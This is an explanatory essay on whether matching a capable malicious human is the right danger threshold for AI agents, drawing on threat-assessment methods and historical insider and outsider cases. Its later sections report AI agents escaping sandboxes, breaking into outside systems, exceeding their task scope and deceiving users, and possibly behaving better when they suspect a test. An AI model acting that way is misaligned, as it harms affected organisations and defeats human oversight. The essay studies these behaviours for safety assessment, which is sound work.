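# Is human-equivalent capability the right threshold for dangerous AI agents?

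## What does it mean to call an AI agent dangerous once it matches a malicious human?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a terminal. Most agents are built around a large language model. While a chatbot answers a question with text, an agent may search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, or hand part of the job to another agent. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, that agents work "with little to no human oversight", which leaves people less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

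A common rule of thumb, called here the human-equivalence threshold, counts an AI agent as dangerous once it can do what a capable malicious human could do. An agent that can break into a hospital's network as well as a competent criminal meets this threshold, whether or not anyone has ever told it to break into anything. "Dangerous" here works like "flammable" on a can of solvent, as a warning that the agent needs special handling rather than a prediction that it will cause harm.

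### Capability, propensity and access

Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's capability is what it can do if it tries or if someone directs it to, such as forging an invoice well enough to fool an auditor. Its propensity is how often it does a harmful thing it is capable of, and an agent that can forge invoices may never do so. Its access is the systems, money, materials and permissions within its reach. If the agent can read invoices but has no login to the bank, it needs a person to make the payment.

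Harm from an AI agent can come from misuse or misalignment. Misuse is deliberately using an AI system to do harm, as when a dishonest clerk tells an agent to pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended. For example, an agent whose training rewarded it for clearing unpaid bills might fake a manager's approval to clear one more, though nobody wanted that. The clerk might also forge an invoice by hand and only ask a model for advice. Uplift is how much the model improves the clerk's forgery compared with what the best tools available without it would allow.

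The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, separates a model's capabilities from its propensities and circumstances. It lists fourteen capabilities that can be a source of risk, such as offensive hacking and long-range planning. A second list has ten propensities, including "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems. Thirteen further entries cover the model's circumstances, including its access to tools, how easily it can be run at scale, the level of human oversight, and the number and motivation of people who might misuse it. The human-equivalence threshold is based only on capabilities.

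### Where the rule comes from

No single author coined the rule. The closest idea in the research literature comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which sets out how developers might test general-purpose models for the ability to cause disasters. The group included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper proposes testing both what a model can do and its propensity to do harm. Its "simple heuristic" for reading the results is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a blog post for general readers, calls the same idea a rule of thumb.

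Testers assume bad intent and test only whether the model's abilities would be enough to cause harm, so they don't have to find a malicious user or catch the model plotting. Intent matters again if the developer wants to release a model with those abilities, because it then needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

This heuristic judges a model by the size of the harm it could cause, without comparing it to a human. Shevlane and colleagues set the bar high, giving tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples. They remark in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups intent on harm at that scale often fail. The human-equivalence threshold is therefore a different rule. An agent as good as a competent bank fraudster would cross that threshold and still fall far short of extreme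 harm. A model with a destructive ability that no person has ever had could be capable of extreme harm without resembling any criminal.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explicitly compares AI with humans. A tripwire here is an ability that should trigger strong and possibly costly precautions as soon as an AI model has it. Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that at least some humans already have, and pictured the AI as a remote worker who can converse, write code, make plans and use the internet but not be physically present. The guiding question was what risks might follow if an AI had cognitive capabilities similar to those of "a human expert of type X" and could be "copied, run at scale, and deployed to many users".

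The end of that question goes beyond the bare rule. Nobody can copy a human expert, but Karnofsky was asking about a great many equals of the expert at once, in many people's hands. In an earlier post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky had already worried about "human-like skills" in a hostile population of roughly humanity's size or larger. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, similarly describes a system that handles long tasks "in the way a smart employee would" but also runs as millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In these texts, the comparison with a person fixes the skill of one copy, and a good part of the alarm comes from what the writers add to it, such as the number of copies and their speed.

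*How dangerous is human-level AI?*, a forum essay, gives a barer version. It starts from the question of why no human has ever taken over the world and lists several reasons: most people don't want to, the effort would be enormous, failure could mean prison or death, people die easily, and rivals gang up on anyone who gets too far ahead. Only some of these obstacles, the essay argues, would hold for software with human-level understanding and planning. An AI might face the same rivals, for instance, but need not find ambition tiring. The essay's conclusion is close to the rule itself: human-level AI "is already dangerous, because individual humans can be dangerous", and it also has the advantages of being software. Yet the essay also says that human-level AI could be more or less dangerous than individual people, depending on circumstances. It is easier to stop while it exists in only one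 place, for example, because deleting its files is easier than killing a person.

Commenters on forum posts about human-level AI disagreed about what the term assumes. One commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* noted that "human-level" covers a huge range of performance, even within the top one per cent of humanity. Under another post, *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, one participant argued that an AI with the abilities of a single ambitious, charismatic and methodical person might be able to kill everyone, even without copying or improving itself. Somebody replied that such people have tried to wipe out particular groups in the past, and very few succeeded. A third participant objected to the original post's scenario of many fast copies, because a mind running that much faster than a person isn't human-level.

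### Which human, which skill, what access?

That last disagreement shows that the rule can't be used to judge an agent until someone specifies who the capable malicious human is: a novice with a grudge, a trained professional, one of the best in the world, or a whole team.

The reference human varies widely across Karnofsky's list. For basic chemical and biological weapons, the test is whether an AI could guide a college-educated person with no deep relevant expertise as well as an expert adviser would. For hacking, it is whether an AI could raise a moderately resourced state programme to the level of the top intelligence services. For AI research, the AI is compared with the entire staff of the major research teams at a leading AI company, at similar total cost. Persuasion is measured only by the effect per dollar spent, with no reference human.

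A human yardstick can be quite exact. The EU code describes the outside attackers that developers should consider when securing their models as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. The group spends several months and up to one million euros on a single operation, and has major attack infrastructure in place but no existing access to the target. This definition is meant for protecting models from theft, not for judging the models themselves, but it specifies the skill, numbers, time, money and starting access that the phrase "capable malicious human" leaves open.

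Whether an agent matches a malicious human also depends on which skill is compared. A person who can write a working computer exploit can very probably also book a train and stay focused for a month, so one impressive ability is decent evidence of general competence. The inference is weaker for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "jagged" for systems that excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. An agent may equal a criminal at each of five separate skills and still be unable to combine them to commit a crime. Testing practice makes this gap harder to see. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of agents that work from a computer's command line, the dangerous-capability tests that followed Shevlane and colleagues mostly "evaluate isolated capabilities in researcher-designed scenarios". *ANCHOR* itself tests whether agents will help malicious users all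 the way to a harmful product.

A deliberately modest hypothetical agent shows how much the readings differ. A company sells it to test website security. Within a working day, it can find and exploit familiar kinds of flaws as reliably as a professional tester. It has never produced a new kind of attack, and it fails in operations that last for weeks. It answers textbook questions about viruses better than most biologists do, but it cannot work out from a photograph why a cell culture has died. Customers give it only a terminal and the addresses of their own servers.

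| Which human? | In which skill? | With what access? | Does the agent match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Breaking into an ordinary website | The customer's servers | Yes, easily |
| Trained professional | Breaking into an ordinary website | The customer's servers | Yes |
| Trained professional | Stealing a company's secrets over several months | The open internet | No |
| Top expert | Inventing a new kind of attack | Anything the expert wants | No |
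| Team of ten | Breaking into a well-defended company | A million euros and ready infrastructure | No, at least as a single copy |
| Expert biologist | Answering written questions | None needed | Yes |
| Expert biologist | Guiding a novice through laboratory work | A novice with a laboratory | No |

This agent can be called either dangerous or safe, depending on which row one picks. Access alone can change the verdict. With an administrator's stolen password, the agent might complete in an afternoon a theft that would otherwise have taken months, and it would then match the professional without having become more skilful.

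The word "can" is ambiguous, since an agent may succeed alone or only with help. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user can supply an ability the model lacks, or get it from hired online workers or other AI systems. The failure with the dead cell culture matters much less if the user is a good laboratory technician. Replacing a malicious human and advising one are therefore different capabilities to measure, and a system could be well past the threshold as an adviser but far below it as a replacement. Reliability matters too. A human burglar who gets caught nineteen times in twenty is a bad burglar, but it isn't obvious whether to call an agent with the same record dangerous.

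### Why people reach for the rule anyway

The rule still has attractions. Banks, laboratories and armies have long guarded against malicious people, and the same defences might work against an agent that resembles a person. Personnel security, the practice of deciding whom to trust inside an organisation, already uses this comparison. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper from that field, treats AI systems as potential insiders because they too vary in trustworthiness and an outside enemy can turn them against their organisation. An insider is someone with authorised access who uses it to do harm, on purpose or not. The EU code's definition of insider threats likewise covers AI models along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. But the comparison has limits even for people who find it useful. *AI Insider Risk* (2025) warns that AI insiders could be "faster, cheaper and more effective"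 than human ones.

Human performance also gives testers something to measure against. Karnofsky suggests setting volunteers a safe laboratory task about as hard as making a weapon and letting some of them consult a human expert remotely. Their results would show how much difference an expert-level AI adviser might make, and would provide a benchmark for real models. An old precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged physicists fresh from their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. This method stops working when an ability goes far beyond that of the best humans. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that might discover software flaws at a rate no expert has approached. Testers cannot simply check whether such a model matches an expert, so they need another measure.

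The rule also lets people avoid arguing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips humans at nearly everything. Karnofsky said he stayed near human abilities to avoid "entirely speculative scenarios". Somebody who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still agree that software with the skills of a working criminal would be a problem. This makes the threshold easier to agree on, whether or not it is accurate.

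On whether it is accurate, there are four answers to test:

- The rule is about right, because a capable malicious person is a serious danger and an agent with the same abilities deserves the same precautions.
- It triggers too late, because an agent well short of such a person could do as much harm through numbers, speed or the help it gives to others.
- It triggers too early, because most capable malicious people do limited harm, and skill without access, materials and persistence achieves little.
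- It measures the wrong thing, because danger depends less on resemblance to a person than on what an agent can reach, what it tends to do and what stands in its way.

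## How do security agencies judge whether someone is a threat?

People who assess threats for a living have a ready reason to suspect that the human-equivalence threshold measures the wrong thing. Their standard methods count an adversary's ability as only one part of the threat. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer, in an article about the arms race, expressed the idea as a formula:

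> threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer multiplied estimated capability by estimated intent, so the perceived threat is small if either is close to zero. A locksmith can open almost any door in town, but people don't fear the locksmith, who has almost no intent to burgle. A neighbour who wants to rob the house but can't get past the lock isn't much of a threat either. If Singer had added the terms instead, the locksmith would still count as a threat on skill alone. Singer called both terms "estimated" because he was describing how governments perceive each other. A government acts on what it believes about a rival's weapons and plans, and it may be wrong about both.

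Nobody can measure capability or intent in units that would make the multiplication exact, but other fields use the same two factors. RMS, which models catastrophes for insurers, treats the threat from a terrorist group as a function of the group's intent and capability.

### How assessors rate an adversary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a more detailed method for computer security, the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). It typically bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Assessors rate each on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

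Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunities to attack. Intent covers the adversary's goal, from defacing a website to crippling an organisation's core work from inside its network, and how much the adversary minds being noticed. Vandals, near the bottom of the intent scale, don't care about being noticed, while spies who hope to stay in a network for years care a great deal. Targeting is how deliberately the adversary has picked the victim. A bored teenager may attack any site with a known flaw, whereas an intelligence service may study one ministry's staff and suppliers for months. The guide doesn't give a formula for combining the ratings.

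Assessors treat accidents differently. Nobody intends harm when an administrator deletes the wrong database or a disk wears out, so assessors estimate the likelihood from past records and other data. They also rate how widely the damage would spread. A misaligned AI agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. It pursues a goal, as an adversary does, but there may be nobody who wants the damage, as with a worn-out disk. In NIST's list of threat sources, the adversaries are people, organisations and states, and software appears only as something that fails.

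### Multiplying threat by vulnerability and consequence

Knowing how likely an attack is doesn't tell a defender how much to spend on preventing it. By the 2000s, several methods for protecting American infrastructure against terrorism used a longer formula:

> risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat now means the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage a successful attack does. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that burglars will try to rob a warehouse, a 20% chance that an attempt works, and €500,000 of stock inside. The risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × €500,000, or €10,000 a year, which the owner can compare with the price of a better lock.

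The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that multiplying these three terms can mislead. Its inputs are subjective and ambiguous, and the formula ignores correlations among them. The risks to separate targets can't simply be added together, and the scores don't show how best to divide a budget.

Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the average chance of success can give the wrong answer when the two are correlated. Suppose the warehouse has a guard who works every other night and stops every attempt, while every attempt on the other nights succeeds. Burglars come on half of all nights. An owner who averages over the whole month multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and expects a theft on one night in four. But if the burglars have watched the guard, they come only on unguarded nights and succeed every time, so a theft occurs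 on one night in two. Multiplying by the chance of success on the nights the burglars choose would give the right answer, but the owner cannot learn that chance by inspecting the door.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which the formula leads a defender to choose the worse of two defences. An attacker must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either plan kills a million people if it succeeds and nobody has prepared for it. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. The defender expects the attacker to choose B because it is more likely to succeed. On that assumption, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, and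 splitting the budget saves 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Splitting the budget then saves 576,000 lives on average, while concentrating on B still saves 540,000. Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence accordingly. This is necessary because adversaries respond to safeguards by changing their timing, target, resources or method, which NIST calls "threat shifting".

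The criticism also applies to any AI agent that can look for weak spots. Whether the agent attempts something may depend on what it finds, so an assessor can't estimate its capability, access and propensity separately and then multiply them. The formula is still useful as a checklist.

### Writing a design basis threat

The operator of a nuclear plant has to decide how many guards to hire and how thick to make the doors, and a rating of "high" doesn't help much with that. Nuclear regulators therefore often use a design basis threat, a written description of the adversary that a protected site must be able to withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on how to write one. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a guide from 2021, begins with intelligence-gathering. Officials record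 possible adversaries' motives, numbers, weapons, money, skills, persistence and willingness to die. They also consider credible abilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated. The writing then takes five steps:

1. Officials screen the list. They may drop adversaries who couldn't cause unacceptable radiological harm, and then those who have neither the motive nor the intention to do so.
2. They sort the remaining adversaries into types, such as terrorists or criminals. Each type has to combine traits that could realistically occur together, so officials may not simply pile up the worst trait of every group.
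3. They adjust the description for policy reasons. Gaps in the intelligence are a reason to assume a stronger adversary, and cost may be a reason to assume a weaker one.
4. They adapt it to the particular site or transport route.
5. They consult other authorities and affected parties, and one authority takes responsibility for the final text.

The IAEA's model describes an adversary by the number of attackers, their weapons and tools, their willingness to kill or die, and their ability to tamper with the supply chain. If an adversary is too strong for a site's operator to handle, the state takes the main responsibility.

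The form also has rows for insiders. A saboteur may get a job at the plant to attack it later, or a long-serving employee may develop a grudge or give in to threats. Officials have to specify whether the insider helps actively or passively, is violent or not, and what the job allows. A security guard, a maintenance technician and the administrator of a control system have very different opportunities, even if they are equally clever and angry. Under the guide, officials should also plan for insiders who work with outsiders.

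The IAEA counts access as part of an adversary's capability, alongside skills and weapons. For AI agents, treating access as separate from capability is clearer, because an employer can quickly cancel an agent's password, but doing so doesn't remove the agent's skills.

### What the human-equivalence threshold leaves out

The methods break threat down into different factors, but all of them include intent, and all except Singer's brief formula include access.

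| Method | Capability | Intent | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's formula | Estimated capability | Estimated intent | Not separate |
| NIST ratings | Expertise, resources, opportunities | Aims, caution and choice of target | Insider or outsider; how the system is connected |
| Threat × vulnerability × consequence | Affects threat and vulnerability | Affects threat | Affects vulnerability |
| IAEA design basis threat | Numbers, skills, weapons, tools | Motivation and intention | Counted under capability |
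| Human-equivalence threshold | Compared with a malicious human | Assumed to be bad | Left out |

One serious argument for leaving out intent is that it is hard to read and can change quickly. Satellites can show a government how many missile silos a rival has, but not whether the rival will later decide to attack. A new ruler could make that decision within a week, while defences take years to build. Planning for the worst wastes some money, but it leaves a government prepared if a rival's intent changes. The IAEA guide warns officials to be careful about excluding a highly capable adversary only because it seems to lack a motive. Even for less hazardous material, the guide suggests considering a design basis threat when a highly capable group's intentions are unknown.

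The argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because an AI agent, unlike a locksmith, can take its purpose from whoever gives it instructions. A criminal may rent the same model that a hospital uses. Someone who steals the model can retrain it, and a web page can contain hidden instructions that divert an agent from its task. A developer who finds no harmful tendencies in a model still doesn't know what the next customer will use it for. This is a good reason to assume misuse or misalignment when judging what a model could do, as Shevlane and colleagues do.

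Yet nuclear officials assume bad intent unless evidence shows otherwise. They can rule out a capable adversary as a threat after considering whether its apparent motive fits the harm in question and how much they trust their information. They record their reasons and reconsider if relevant new information arrives. Under the human-equivalence threshold, evidence about intent cannot change whether an AI agent counts as dangerous.

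### The same agent in two jobs

Leaving out access is harder to defend. Suppose an agent is as good at breaking into networks as a professional criminal. A museum runs it on a computer with no network connection, where it sorts visitors' comments for a curator to read. A hospital group gives the same agent an administrator's password, lets it install software on every machine and leaves it running overnight. The agent is equally skilled in both places, so it meets the threshold in both.

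Invented figures show how much this hides. Suppose that in either job the agent has a 1% chance per year of attempting something harmful. At the museum, an attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and a successful one would cost €10,000 to put right, so the expected loss is ten cents a year. At the hospital, an attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding, and a successful one would cost €50 million, so the expected loss is €450,000 a year.

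The museum may end up paying for precautions it doesn't need. The error at the hospital could be worse. If the hospital switches to a cheaper, clumsier agent that is far less capable than a criminal, the rule no longer gives any warning, even though the agent has the same password and could wipe the patient records with one bad command.

A defender of the rule can reply that access can change. Someone may connect the museum's computer to the internet, and a skilled enough agent may find its own way out, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The IAEA guide gives this argument some support, because it tells officials to ignore a plant's existing security measures when deciding which adversaries to plan for, partly because an operator might later remove them. But the plant's protection still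 counts later, when the regulator evaluates whether that protection could defeat the adversary described.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno and published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, brings access back into the assessment of AI. It compares the path to a harmful outcome to a ladder leading up to a gate. The rungs are the things an actor needs, such as expertise, money, materials, access, staff or an audience, and the outcome becomes feasible once the actor reaches the gate. The gate's height represents the difficulty of the task, not the severity of the harm. Most actors already have some of what they need, and AI can supply some of the rest.

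How much a model adds to a threat depends on what the person or group still lacks. A novice may get an explanation of uranium enrichment from a model but still have no centrifuges, while a state with reactors and trained engineers might find the same explanation much more useful. Similarly, a model can write large amounts of propaganda for someone with no audience, but it will have little effect. Musheno considers a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

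This test can give a different result from the human-equivalence threshold in either direction. An agent far below expert level may supply the one thing a capable group lacks, while an agent equal to a top expert may add little to a team that already employs several. An agent may be able to carry out most of a hacking operation by itself, since the work can take place entirely online, but biological and nuclear weapons also require materials and facilities. The test identifies who could carry out an attack but not who would want to, and Musheno treats misalignment as a separate question.

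### What can anyone know about an AI's intent?

In a threat assessment of an AI agent, the practical substitute for intent is the agent's propensity to do harm, which can be studied without settling whether the agent has intentions in the way a spy does. Propensity is in one way easier to study than human intent, because testers can put a model in the same tempting situation a thousand times, which no intelligence service can do with a foreign general. Testers can often read the model's written reasoning as well.

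METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has assessed AI agents much as a detective assesses a suspect, by looking at their means, motive and opportunity. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Motive meant whether the agents might attempt harmful actions. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. The four companies took part voluntarily and could redact information or withdraw without public notice, so the report can give only limited reassurance.

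METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded the scope of its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case.

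The 44 cases don't show how often agents misbehave, though, because nobody knows how many tasks went by without incident. The list also reflects how METR compiled it. Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from reports that Anthropic published with its models, compared with three from OpenAI. This could be because Anthropic's agents behave worse or only because Anthropic publishes more. METR adds that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much more severe cases.

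Even when the total is known, the rate depends heavily on the situation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

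Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others of similar or worse severity. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts contained enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and an agent with no connection can't break into outside systems. This figure and the earlier one also cover different models and different kinds of misconduct, so neither measures a single propensity for misconduct that applies to Claude in general.

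These cases also look unlike ordinary malice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The agents broke into companies while working on a security exercise, whereas a criminal would do so to get something valuable or to hurt somebody. They would rate very low on NIST's scale of intent, which rises with the damage an adversary seeks, yet they got into real systems. Comparing an agent with a malicious human can therefore mislead people about what to look for as well as how much to worry.

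Investigators may be able to learn where such behaviour comes from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for outside researchers to study the "motives" behind serious incidents. They would rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for earlier misbehaviour. Ideally they would also remove parts of the data to see how the resulting behaviour changes, a test that detectives cannot run on a human suspect's upbringing.

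### When propensity falls and capability doesn't

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test Anthropic built to find out what agents do when they could break the rules. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. Siren gives the agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help finish it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

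Two hypothetical agents illustrate how such a change affects a threat assessment. The older one oversteps its limits in 40% of tempting scenarios. The newer one is somewhat better at finding software flaws but oversteps in only 4%.

The successor is more capable, but its measured propensity to overstep is a tenth of its predecessor's. In Singer's formula, a drop that large would greatly reduce the threat unless capability had grown by about as much. A rule based only on capability doesn't account for this drop, or for the effect of simple deployment changes such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that such changes cut reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96% without affecting the agent's skill.

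A large caveat to these results is that models often suspect they are being tested and may behave better because of it. In separate behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model than Mythos 5, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts showed such signs, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

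For the two invented agents, awareness at that level wouldn't explain the whole improvement. If the successor had the same underlying tendency as the older agent, and suspicion of a test prevented all misconduct in 43% of scenarios, the rate would fall from 40% to about 23%, still far above the successor's 4%. But real sandbox scenarios may look more like tests than the audit scenarios do, and the internal signs may not reveal all the awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

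A planner who prefers to assume the worst can also point out that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations. A good result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor, and Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deploying them.

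## How much harm have capable malicious people done?

The argument for a human-equivalence threshold relies on a comparison with human wrongdoers, so it matters how much harm capable people have done. The amount varies enormously, and skill explains less of the variation than one might expect. A rich cult with its own chemists killed far fewer people than it hoped to, while an office worker with a good memory passed American secrets to Cuba for sixteen years.

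### Outsiders: a cult and a government

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by the guru Shoko Asahara, came close to being the kind of capable, malicious actor the rule is about. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars by some estimates, and members with graduate training in chemistry and biology. It bought land, equipment and chemicals through its own companies, and the police hesitated to investigate it because it was a registered religion. The group worked on biological and chemical weapons for about five years.

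Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to spread disease and toxins killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. Its nerve gas killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where thousands of others needed medical care. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had hoped for destruction on the scale of a war. The police were already planning to raid the group, and its leaders rushed the subway attack to distract them. The raids began two days later and ended the programme. Researchers who interviewed the imprisoned scientists years later blamed much of the failure on a lack of hands-on experience, even though the scientists were well funded and educated.

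The most expensive case was an attack by a government. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program disguised as ordinary ransomware that spread from computer to computer and destroyed the data on them. Its makers were salaried hackers who had spent years attacking Ukrainian targets. Weeks earlier, they had secretly taken over the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program, so their victims installed NotPetya as a routine update. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild thousands of computers, and NotPetya even hit firms in Russia.

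Nobody stopped NotPetya in time, and the damage ended as companies unplugged their machines and rebuilt them. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020, but Russia hasn't handed them over. Since the attackers were a state team, the $10 billion in damage is poor evidence of what one capable criminal can do, but it shows how much harm a few people can cause using computers, without the laboratories and raw materials that Aum needed.

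### Insiders: a scientist, two spies and a leaker

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught the disease, and five of them died. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a study of past security failures for managers of nuclear sites, names Bruce Ivins as the likely sender on the best available evidence. Ivins was a senior scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, with two decades of experience and permission to handle anthrax. The letters ended without anyone stopping the sender, and investigators took years to settle on Ivins. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case against him was never tested in court.

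Bunn and Sagan think Ivins probably didn't mean to kill anyone. He apparently wanted to make the country worry about anthrax again, which would bring money and prestige to his own research. They argue that if he had wanted to kill many people, the toll would probably have been much larger. If they are right, the five deaths resulted from recklessness by someone with great ability and access, and they are a poor measure of how many people he could have killed on purpose.

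Robert Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than twenty years while working for the FBI. He worked in counterintelligence, so he could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. He also avoided postings that would have required a lie detector test. The FBI identified him in 2000 from a file on Moscow's unnamed source, which it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer, and arrested him the following year. A 2003 Justice Department review found that he went undetected for so long more because of the FBI's weak internal security than because he was exceptionally cunning.

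Ana Montes was the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001. She memorised documents at her desk and typed them up at home, so a search of her bag would have found nothing. She had access to the identities of American covert agents. A colleague reported a suspicion about her in 1996, but her answers satisfied the investigator who interviewed her. About four years later, the investigator learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban spy and thought of her again. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

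Edward Snowden administered computer systems for the National Security Agency as a contractor. Over several months he copied a huge number of classified files, and nobody stopped him before he flew to Hong Kong. He gave the files to journalists in 2013. People dispute whether he was malicious, but the security breach was the same either way. Snowden says he acted to expose unlawful surveillance, and an American appeals court ruled in 2020 that one of the programmes he revealed was illegal.

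### Does access matter more than skill?

Hanssen, Montes and Snowden were competent, but so were thousands of their colleagues. The three could do so much damage because their employers had already given them access. Similarly, Bunn and Sagan report that in every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known, an insider either took the material or helped. In one database of thefts by insiders at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41% of the thefts.

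CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has gathered more than a thousand insider cases since the early 2000s. The collection began with a joint study with the US Secret Service. That study became the main basis for CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006). Its banking and finance section covered 23 incidents, and in 87% of them the insiders used only simple, legitimate commands, like those a clerk might use to approve payments.

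Outsiders often succeed by using an insider's access. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. They kidnapped the managers' families and made the managers open it. A court later acquitted one of the managers of taking part willingly. NotPetya's makers similarly used a software supplier's access to its customers by hiding their attack in its updates.

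These cases can't prove that access matters more than skill in general, because a collection of insider crimes includes only people who had access and leaves out skilled outsiders who got in unnoticed. Skill was also essential in two of the cases above. A cleaner at Ivins's laboratory could hardly have prepared the letters, and it took expert hackers to capture the accounting firm's update system. A fairer conclusion is that skill and access can partly substitute for each other, because skilled attackers can create access and people with enough access need little skill.

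Attackers may need neither if the defenders are careless. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two fellow protesters cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms, but the guards had grown used to false ones. The protesters hammered on the wall and poured blood on it, but they did little damage because they had come to protest.

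### How an employee becomes a threat

Most known insiders turned against their employer after joining, rather than being planted by an enemy. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe the usual course in four steps. First, an employee arrives with some vulnerability, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or friends in a hostile group. Second, the employee goes through a stressful event, such as a bad review, a debt or a death in the family. Third, the employee begins to behave in ways that worry others. Fourth, the employer ignores the signs or makes things worse by handling them badly.

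One chief information officer, fired for spying on executives' messages, launched hacking attacks on the company several years later. After he was caught, he blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. In the sabotage cases CERT's researchers analysed, 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. Bunn and Sagan recount that supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand from 97% of the saboteurs.

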